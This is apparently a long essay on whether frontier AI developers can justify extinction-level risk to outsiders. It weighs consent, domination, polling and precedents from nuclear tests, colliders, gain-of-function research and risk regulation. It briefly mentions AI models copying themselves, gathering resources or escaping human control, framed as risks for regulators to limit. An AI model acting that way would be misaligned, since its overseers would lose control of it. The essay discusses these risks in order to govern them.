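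Carlsmith is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does good by acting against its commercial interests, especially if the losses would be crippling. A delay of a few weeks that investors welcome is weak evidence that it would do so. We would learn much more if Anthropic held back a finished model for many months while a competitor took its customers. The company says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it could publish how much it gave up each time.

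A developer that believes it improves the outcome should also be able to say what would change its mind. For instance, it could announce that it will leave the frontier if its rivals' safeguards have not improved after two years, or if their releases have sped up in response to its own. Anthropic's policy calls for a statement of the benefits of continuing whenever the company relies on marginal risk, but it doesn't require an estimate of what would happen if Anthropic left.

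## Can the public consent to the risk?

Even a developer that makes everyone safer is making the decision for them. In medicine, a surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still needs the patient's informed consent, which means that the patient understands what the operation involves, is free to refuse, and agrees beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this requirement gives one non-expert a veto, even against many expert physicians.

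Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* discusses another project that would affect everybody, deliberately altering the climate. He gives two reasons for wanting consent to it. Consent can make an institution's decisions legitimate, and it can justify a risk to the particular person who bears it.

### A veto for eight billion people

Suppose each person near a planned railway has an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that nobody objects is about 37% if the railway affects a thousand people, and less than 1% if it affects five thousand. So a rule that everyone must consent would stop nearly every large project, good or bad. Without the rule, some people bear a risk they have refused. Häggström describes the same dilemma for AI. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who judges risks by whether they are part of a fair exchange. Hansson holds that informed consent requires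 a veto, because anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Hansson has two further objections to borrowing the idea from medicine. One is that companies often can't say exactly whom a project will affect. OpenAI could hardly have asked Hugging Face to approve a test that was never supposed to reach it. This objection matters less for extinction, which would affect everyone alive.

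Hansson's main objection is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal without involving them in finding alternatives. Even if OpenAI held a worldwide vote on its next model, voters could not choose a slower or narrower one unless OpenAI put it on the ballot. He thinks consent may still suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees. But an engineer who accepts the danger when she joins Anthropic can't withdraw from it later, because resigning would not protect her from a catastrophe.

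The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends a collective form of informed consent. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate for groups, and that where it isn't, each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake. If you own land that means nothing to you, and other people can survive only by using it, you should not be able to stop them. If a project threatens your health, you should have much more say than someone it merely inconveniences.

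Extinction threatens everyone's life, so Varelius's rule, applied to frontier AI, comes close to giving everyone in the world an equal vote. A dying woman who hopes for a cure also has her life at stake, so she would have as strong a claim to be heard as a healthy man who wants to wait. The rule would give them both a say, which they now lack, but not a veto.

### Does using AI count as agreeing?

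Using a chatbot is not tacit consent to a risk of extinction, for the reasons Simmons gave. Wong calls a subtler version of the argument implied consent. People already live with cars, aeroplanes and power stations, so perhaps we can infer that they accept any new technology that is about as dangerous.

Wong lists several problems with this inference. It needs an objective scale for comparing dangers, and nobody knows the probabilities for a technology with no track record. It lets experts announce what everyone else has agreed to. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and carry over from the market to other parts of life. A woman who accepts some chance of breaking her leg while skiing hasn't agreed to the same chance of her neighbour's dog breaking it.

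The comparison would not help frontier developers much anyway. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) puts the chance of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day for ten years would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in a crash. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction over the same period is at least 800 times higher. If the true figure is tiny, as sceptics believe, the comparison would help developers much more, but it still would not show that anyone had agreed to the risk.

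### What people would agree to if asked

A developer could instead say that people would consent if they understood the situation. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it is closely related to the contractualist's question about which principles people could reasonably reject. It is easy to apply because nobody has to ask the public, and it can also cover children and people not yet born.

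Hypothetical consent is easy to obtain because nobody has to be asked, but this is also its weakness. Even if you would have lent a colleague your car, she has no right to take it without asking. Hypothetical agreement may show that an arrangement is fair or sensible, but Wong observes that the fairness is then what justifies it, and the consent adds nothing. Whoever describes the imaginary people also has a lot of control over what they decide. Wong thinks this is especially serious for projects that change the conditions of human life, because reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, and no single imaginary person can represent them all.

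The answer also depends on which options the imaginary people have. In the invented case, a careful developer cuts the total risk from 12% to 10%. If the only alternative is to leave everything to its rivals, most people would choose the developer. But if they could also choose an enforced halt with a 3% risk, many would prefer that, and their agreement to the 10% would look more like a hostage's agreement to the less violent of two kidnappers. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals applies here too. A developer that appeals to what people would choose has to include options that it can't achieve alone but that companies and governments could achieve together.

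### Consent by vote

Large projects usually go ahead with political approval. A parliament passes a law, an agency issues a permit, and people who voted against the government accept the result because they had a vote and can try again at the next election. Wong describes a similar proposal by the climate researchers Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who would let legitimate political institutions decide about geoengineering, provided they represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

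Wong points out that the kind of consent people ask for tends to follow from the politics they favour. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions look for explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept less. He thinks both sides should defend their politics openly and not treat one model of consent as obviously correct.

An American developer might claim a mandate because the elected president rejected a slowdown. This argument is stronger than any based on chatbot subscriptions, but voters choose a president on many issues at once, and declining to stop a company is different from authorising it to take a particular risk. A law would come much closer to consent if it licensed the training of dangerous models, stated how much risk was acceptable and let the legislature withdraw the licence.

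Such a law would still leave many people out:

- **People in other countries.** Americans are about 4% of the world's population and can't consent for the rest. States could agree to a treaty, but if all of them had to sign, any one of them would have a veto, and if they didn't, the dissenting states would be in the same position as the dissenting citizens. Many governments also don't represent their own people.
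- **Children.** Parents can consent to an operation on a child, but only if it serves the child's interests. They can't trade her safety for their own cure. So parents who vote on AI can speak for their children only by asking what is good for them, and a child may have seventy more years to lose.
- **Future people.** Nobody can ask them, and an absolute requirement to do so would rule out almost everything, including having children. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, concludes that informed consent gives us no reason to restrict genetic changes that people will inherit. If he is right, a concern for future people has to rest on their interests. One thing we can do for them is to avoid decisions that they could not reverse.

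*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that a refusal to consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden, given the worsening climate and the lack of action on it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a dangerous race to build AI. But solar geoengineering responds to a danger that already exists, whereas frontier developers are producing much of the danger that makes their work seem urgent.

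### Living under someone else's power

A slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Republican philosophers, who have nothing to do with the American party, say that he is unfree because he is dominated, meaning that someone has power over him and nothing but that person's own will limits its use. They think this is wrong even if the master uses his power well.

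Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea to AI. They ask three questions about any risk: who decides on it, who benefits from it, and who is exposed to it. Following the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, they classify relationships by how these roles are divided.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | You | You | You | A climber goes up a mountain alone |
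| Paternalist | Someone else | You | You | A robotaxi company decides how its cars will carry passengers |
| Guarantor | Someone else | You | The one who decides | Microsoft promises to pay if its AI tools lead users to infringe copyright |
| Externality | Someone else | The one who decides | You | A factory fouls a river that others drink from |
| Adjudicatory | A third person | One group | Another group | A regulator approves an airport near a village |

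A frontier developer has several of these relationships at once. It is a paternalist towards a patient whom its models may cure or kill. It is closer to the factory in its relationship with a farmer who would lose more than she gained. Its staff are also exposed to the risk, but they have a part in the decision.

For a risk to count as dominating, the person exposed must depend on the decision-maker, have less power, and be unable to limit or control the decision. Douglas and colleagues borrow an example about self-driving taxis from the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm. The passengers depend on the company, but it doesn't dominate them, because they chose to get in and it is accountable to them. Cyclists and other drivers on the same street didn't choose to be exposed. They can campaign for a ban, but only traffic law limits the risk the company may expose them to. So the company dominates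 them, even if its cars drive well.

By these tests, outsiders have a complaint against a developer even if its founders are honest, skilled and eager to do good. For example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its reasons may have been good, but the outsiders whom the commitment protected had no part in the decision and could not have prevented it. OpenAI's agreement with California protects outsiders better in this respect, because the company can't simply rewrite it, although only the attorney general can enforce it.

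Douglas and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker's ethical responsibilities can also keep dependence from turning into domination. This seems too generous if only the decision-maker enforces them, since a kind master also has moral duties to his slave but still dominates him. A rule that both sides know about, and that someone other than the decision-maker can enforce, would help outsiders.

A developer can reply that domination is not a measure of risk. Most people would rather face a 10% danger from one company they can't control than a 12% danger from several they can't control either. It can add that leaving the frontier would free nobody, because outsiders would still be subject to its rivals. Both points are correct, and they suggest that the complaint supports outside control of all developers more than withdrawal by one of them. A developer that wanted to stop dominating people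 could ask for laws that bind it, and could give a regulator the information and power needed to halt its work.

Giving the power to a state might only change who controls the public, and a government with a monopoly on superintelligence would be harder to resist than any company. Carlsmith thinks that ideally no single company or government would have the power to impose such a risk, though he is less sure that this is achievable for governments.

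### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among its backers. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

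The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description covers only the first condition. Under the second, the ban would stay in place if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if every expert thought it was safe.

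A reader pointed out that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, and asked Carlsmith why he had not. He answered that he supported the right kind of global prohibition, but that the second condition had mostly held him back. He wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need, especially if the requirement went beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. He said he might still sign.

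His hesitation is reasonable, because the statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in or whose buy-in counts. But Häggström argues that the public should be asked even about a safe superintelligence, because the companies' plans would upend the labour market and transform every part of society, and doing this without clear democratic consent would be unjust. He thinks consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and when he wrote this in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

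### How much risk would people accept?

Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, as saying that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. He added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." In fact the institute had polled 2,000 American adults. It released the poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with the statement. Noetel describes an Australian survey that quantified the danger. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives more recent American figures. The table paraphrases the questions.

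| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Noetel | 933 Australians, 2025 | How safe should AI be? | 94% at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Noetel | The same | Would you support a 10-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% yes |
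| Noetel | The same | Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and live 20 years longer? | Half no |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% yes |

The Australian respondents accepted much less risk than the models of expected benefit would justify. Half of them refused a 1% chance of extinction, even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, 20 extra years of life were worth a chance of up to 33%.

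The question about delay shows a similar gap. Four in five respondents supported waiting ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose again that AI would end death on its first day, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Going ahead would then mean 400 million expected deaths, while waiting would mean about 620 million ordinary deaths plus 37 million expected from the remaining risk. Most respondents probably don't believe that AI would end death, and they may also think that losing everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

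These results are some evidence that people would refuse the present risk if they believed the insiders' estimates. But respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay in a survey, and they didn't have to face a dying relative whom the delay might harm. The wording also matters. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a fairly balanced introduction, saying that supporters of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, but few people will object to waiting until a technology is safe. About 58% of respondents also thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to.

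The campaigners also overstate their findings. According to Hardin, only 5% of Americans support the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the same poll found 16% in favour of developing superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible.

Universities that don't campaign for a ban have found milder public attitudes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that people saw both risks and benefits. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults and found that Americans were wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. Neither result shows that the public consents to a 10% risk or firmly wants a ban.

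### Have innovators ever needed a mandate?

One view is that developers should be free to build, while the public decides what to buy and which harms to forbid. The public never voted on the printing press or the internet. Printing spread the quarrels that led to decades of religious war, but few people now wish it had needed public approval. Many inventions looked frightening or useless until people tried them, and a public that had to approve each one in advance would have rejected some of the best.

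This is a good reply if the chance of catastrophe is very small. Nobody thinks a company needs a public vote before releasing better spreadsheet software. The reply also has some force against the second condition of the Statement on Superintelligence, strong public buy-in, because it is hard to name a safe technology that had to show public support first.

The argument that innovators have always gone ahead without asking is much weaker if the danger is large. Printing presses spread from town to town, and rulers and readers had centuries to respond to their effects. That kind of correction is impossible after human extinction. The historical claim is also false. Railway companies in nineteenth-century Britain generally needed an Act of Parliament for a new line, largely because they wanted to take other people's land, and frontier AI developers put more than land at risk.

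### What if the majority is wrong?

Most voters know little about how AI works, and their opinions may be unstable. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list three things that might cause human extinction within a century, about a third of the American respondents mentioned AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70% after a single talk. These 89 people had chosen to come and were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. A skilled speaker arguing the other side might have lowered the audience's estimate by as much.

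Voters may also decide on issues other than catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. A government could win a vote on AI by promising to protect jobs and learn almost nothing about how much danger people would accept.

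Still, the public's ignorance about AI doesn't clearly support the developers' case. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 79% of those who knew most about what AI can do thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. People who work in AI were more open to unrestricted development, but they have more to gain from it. And when patients misunderstand a treatment, doctors are supposed to explain it before going ahead. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so they are badly placed to cite the public's ignorance as a reason for not asking for its consent.

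The treatment of minorities is a harder problem. Suppose that 60% of voters accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for cures. The other 40% would face the same danger without having agreed to it. Democracies normally limit what a majority may do to a minority, and few would let one town vote to test a possibly lethal drug on everyone in the region. But a majority that votes to wait also harms a minority, because some sick people will die who might have lived. The two cases differ somewhat, since the sick would die of their diseases rather than from something the voters did, but that difference would matter little to the sick.

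Varelius's rule would give both minorities extra weight, though it can't satisfy both. A constitution could require more than a bare majority for a decision that might kill everyone, as many already do for changes to basic rights. That would favour caution. Besides the size of the loss, one reason to do so is that voters who decide to wait can change their minds at the next election, though that will be too late for some patients. They couldn't reverse a decision to go ahead if it ended in extinction.

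## How do other fields justify endangering outsiders?

Governments and scientists have often endangered outsiders without holding a vote. Some simply took the risk and were lucky that it caused no harm. Others work under rules about how much danger they may create and who decides.

### Setting fire to the air

Some physicists feared that the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity and held in New Mexico in July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated whether this reaction could sustain itself. It could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than hot electrons cooled it by giving off radiation. Where the three were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater, and they still found that the air always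 lost energy faster than it gained it. At the highest temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could have made enough air that hot.

Häggström compares the call for further work at the end of the physicists' report with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, where OpenAI wrote that "further research is needed" on the model's ability to copy itself and gather resources. The parallel is weaker than it looks because Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the physicists' report to 1946, a year after the nuclear test, so we can't learn from it what written doubts the project's leaders overrode.

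The bomb's builders judged the risk themselves, in secret, and don't seem to have had an agreed standard. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, offered one in an interview published in 1959. He reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number, because the physicists' report contains no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. If Compton meant that limit seriously, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of some 2.3 billion.

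The Trinity test didn't ignite the atmosphere, but its radioactive fallout drifted over ranches and small towns whose residents had received no warning. It took until 2025 for Congress to extend federal compensation to people who had lived in these parts of New Mexico and later developed certain cancers.

### The collider and the Moon

In 1999, newspapers asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would turn every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that no strangelet like this could form. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

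Two groups of physicists used evidence of this kind to calculate upper limits on the risk. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reasoned that natural strangelets would also destroy stars. It used the observed rate of stellar explosions to put the risk below 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. The group reviewing the matter for Brookhaven relied on the Moon's survival. Its limits depended on its assumptions, and it wrote that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It later tightened its weakest limit to 1 in 100,000.

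Kent multiplied these risk limits by the six billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths for CERN's limit and up to 60,000 for Brookhaven's weakest revised limit. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The head of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd", and expected values do behave strangely when probabilities are tiny. But the group had itself made a worse mistake by claiming that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. A risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, over 50 million decades, gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

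The figures Kent criticised were upper limits on the risk. The evidence from the Moon and the stars could not rule out a risk that high, but the true risk could still have been zero, and he accepted that the theoretical arguments might have been enough on their own. After his criticism, the Brookhaven group removed its reassuring words and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version. The collider had started in 2000 and did no harm.

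Some people at the two laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for saying that far more die of natural causes. The same reply works against a developer that calls its risk small compared with its rivals', but not against one that lowers the total risk. The collider would have added to the total, since it did nothing to stop asteroids.

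Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he also wanted one group to make the case for safety and another to look for flaws in it. The chance that a safety argument is wrong can be much larger than the risk calculated in it. If one in 10,000 such arguments contains a fatal mistake, a calculated risk of one in a billion is far less reassuring than it seems.

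### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or bacterium in ways that may make it deadlier or more infectious. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Such work can show which mutations to watch for and help with vaccines, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Leading flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments in January 2012, and their pause lasted about a year.

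The American government then began to write rules. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, its policies since 2013 have had three parts: a description of the research that needs extra review, principles that all such research must satisfy, and a review by officials above the agency funding it. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it studied the risks and benefits. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis prepared for that study, Selgelid (2016) proposed that the benefits should be in proportion to the risks, that scientists should make the risks as small and as manageable as possible, and that the burdens should be shared fairly.

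A 2017 framework added that there must be no safer and equally effective way to answer the same scientific question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that a different experiment can promote the same values. If the purpose is to protect people from flu, a better way of making vaccines may achieve this without anyone creating a more infectious virus. Likewise, an AI developer may be right that there is no safer way to build a particular model, but it should also ask whether there is a safer way to get the cures the model is meant to help produce.

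The current rules are stricter. Under the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, federal agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research at all. The ban covers research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. For projects that might cross this line, the rules include the following:

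- The researchers and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the project from crossing the line.
- A single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, recommends whether to fund it.
- The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects raise no such concern.
- If an experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the researcher must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can cost up to five years of federal funding.

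The policy requires review of a project if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it sets no numerical limit. So the government could forbid some experiments without an agreed probability of a pandemic.

Under these rules, a good purpose counts in a project's favor but does not exempt it from review. The policy directs reviewers to weigh the project's possible contribution to new medicines against its possible harm. In a public health emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, officials may ask for a review within 30 days instead of the usual 90, provided that the expected benefits exceed the risks.

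The review body was due by mid-October. Federal funding for all potentially dangerous gain-of-function research stays suspended until that body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance.

The policy's bans apply only to federally funded work, which leaves a large gap. Institutions that take no federal money are encouraged to follow similar procedures, and the government says it will explore rules for private research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself, saying she would rather invest in safe facilities than take "the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect and treat disease. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*,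 were concerned that an executive order of May 2025 left local safety committees central to identifying dangerous projects. Drawing on their experience of an earlier federal board that included a bioethicist, they proposed several layers of review for the consequences to society.

### Bystanders in medical research

A patient who joins a drug trial must give informed consent, and an ethics board must approve the risks. Her family and neighbours get much less protection. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and don't require their consent.

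The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman began writing about these bystanders because gene therapy often uses modified viruses, which patients can shed and pass on. In 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) faced a similar problem when researchers wanted to infect healthy volunteers with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects, to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could consent and be confined for a time, but the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* explains that they might still have infected others through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes.

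An expert panel that included Kimmelman advised against the study. According to *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a report on a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections, the panel wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero. Nobody could promise this, because nobody knew how long the volunteers would stay infectious. A Zika vaccine was an excellent goal, but the panel found that this study would contribute less to it than it seemed, since the companies developing vaccines didn't plan to wait for the results. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, members of the panel proposed a new review mechanism to deal with such questions in advance.

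Holly Fernandez Lynch, a lawyer and bioethicist, told the workshop that "near zero" may be too strict. American rules let researchers enrol people without consent if the risk is no greater than the risks of daily life, and she saw no need to protect bystanders more strictly than these participants. She also considered negligence law, which allows people to impose reasonable risks on others. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether it could be done with less risk, and whether those exposed can protect themselves. Nir Eyal, who chaired the session, asked whether bystanders might get too much protection, for instance if protecting them stopped trials of HIV cures from succeeding. A doctor who worked on such trials thought this was not happening.

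In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, Hausman (2007) thinks bystanders need stricter protection than participants. A participant knows about a risk, accepts it and may get something in return, while a bystander may face a risk without knowing about it, being able to escape it or getting anything for it. By this reasoning, outsiders should have more protection from an AI developer's risks than its customers have, because outsiders never made an agreement with the developer.

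The scholars also disagree about who should protect bystanders. David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued that ethics boards already have a general duty to prevent harm and should extend it to bystanders who are directly affected. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, took a similar view in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. Hausman disagreed. He described an ethics board in Wisconsin that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying man. The patient had little to lose, but the liver might have brought a new infectious disease into the human population. The board considered only the patient, after receiving assurances that others knew of the wider danger. Hausman thinks a board attached to one institution has too narrow a view to decide what risks the public should bear, and that representative institutions should make those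 rules. His argument applies even more strongly to a safety committee inside an AI company.

In 2020, researchers wanted to infect volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19. Fernandez Lynch and other ethicists drew up standards for these studies. They required the risks to participants, staff and third parties to be as small as possible, reasonable in relation to the study's social value, and below an upper limit. A study had to meet all three conditions, even though the pandemic made the research urgent.

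### Limits in numbers

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set numerical limits on risk. The best-known British scheme comes from the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If an industrial site gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the HSE normally regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. If the chance is below about 1 in a million, the HSE usually asks the operator to do little more. In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

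An operator must take any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that English judges set in 1949 after a coal miner's death. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. Over 40 years, that comes to 0.04 expected deaths. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, removing the danger is worth £80,000. A cost slightly above that isn't grossly disproportionate, so the factory would still have to pay it. If inspectors drew the line at ten times the benefit, the factory would have to pay up to £800,000.

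Other limits apply to accidents that kill many people at once. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes them in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), and Dutch authorities long used a guideline for chemical sites. A 2024 advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration gives figures for failures of aircraft systems.

| Source | What could happen | Highest tolerated frequency |
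|---|---|---|
| HSE | An industrial accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| ONR | A nuclear accident kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
| Dutch guideline | A chemical accident kills 10 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Dutch guideline | It kills 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Dutch guideline | It kills 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion a year |
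| FAA | A failure seriously injures or kills a few people | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| FAA | A failure kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

Under the Dutch guideline, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. If only the total number of deaths mattered, ten times rarer would be enough. One reason for the extra caution is that a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and ruin trust in a whole industry. Another is that nobody has much experience of very rare disasters, so estimates of their frequency are less reliable. Critics reply that a death is just as bad when it happens alone, and that money spent on preventing one huge accident might save more lives if spent on preventing many small ones.

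Aviation regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. They then divided that rate by 100, assuming that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically. They thus set a limit on the total risk and divided it among the individual dangers, whereas AI developers tend to consider one model at a time. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

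None of these regulators was thinking about human extinction. But if we keep the expected number of deaths the same as under the ONR's upper limit, an accident that kills eight billion people should have a chance of no more than about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Kent did a similar calculation with 1992 British limits for radioactive waste and found that the chance should be less than 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if we count future generations. He expected some people to call such limits utopian, and nobody could prove that any new technology meets them.

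Still, insiders' estimates of AI risk far exceed these limits. Hubinger's figure for all AI developers together is about 1% a year, which is 80 billion times the ONR-derived limit. Even if he has overestimated the danger by a factor of a million, the risk is still 80,000 times the limit. Sceptics who think there is no danger would do better to explain why the catastrophe could not happen, as physicists did for strangelets.

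### Which tests carry over to AI?

People in most of these fields, at least when they do this well, ask whether society can get the same value more safely and whether the risks are as small as possible. They also ask whether the reviewers have a stake in the outcome, whether the risk has a limit, and whether someone will compensate the victims.

The question about value applies easily to AI, and it is a problem for developers who say that a rival would build the same model anyway. If that is true, the rival would also deliver most of the same cures. The Zika panel discounted the value of a study because vaccine companies would go ahead without it, and a developer should discount its own benefits in the same way. It can claim credit for delivering those benefits sooner or more safely, but not for all of AI's benefits.

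The duty to reduce risks also applies to AI developers, and meeting it would be expensive. At £2 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth £16 billion, even before inspectors add any margin for gross disproportion. Few precautions would cost too much by this test if they worked. But no one knows how much safer an extra month of testing makes a model, whereas engineers can roughly estimate the benefit of adding a second valve to a reactor.

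Independent review doesn't require people to agree on probabilities. AI companies might object that most of the people who understand frontier models work for them, but particle physicists could have said the same about colliders. Not all reviewers need to be experts in building the technology. For example, the new American review body for pathogens must include specialists in ethics, law enforcement and public health.

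A limit on the risk is the hardest test to apply to AI. Nuclear and aviation regulators can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts, and collider physicists could point to the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, but AI developers have nothing comparable for a superintelligence. A regulator could borrow from the pathogen rules and forbid work that could lead to certain outcomes, such as training a model that experts think could plausibly escape human control. Experts would disagree about what is plausible, but they would be judging a particular model.

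Compensation can make up for some of the harm from AI, but not for extinction. American reactor operators must contribute to a fund of about $16 billion for the victims of a nuclear accident, and AI companies could pay into a similar fund for victims of break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face.

Developers can fairly say that competition also makes their position different. Boeing and Airbus are rivals too, but both must meet the same standards to sell an aircraft, so neither gains by skipping a safety test. No regulator can hold every AI developer to the same standards. That is a stronger reason to create one than to do without tests in the meantime. The flu researchers paused their work together without a law requiring it, though they were a small group with much less money at stake. The United States also stopped funding the most dangerous pathogen research without waiting for other countries,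 even though foreign laboratories could carry on.

The second difference is that AI could bring far greater benefits than a collider, and strict rules can lead to deaths. If limits on reactors lead a country to burn coal instead, more people die, because coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A developer could argue that regulators should tolerate more risk from a technology that might cure most diseases. That argument is reasonable within the range where regulators weigh costs against benefits. But the possible harm from AI is greater too, and under the British scheme, benefits normally can't justify a risk above a certain level.

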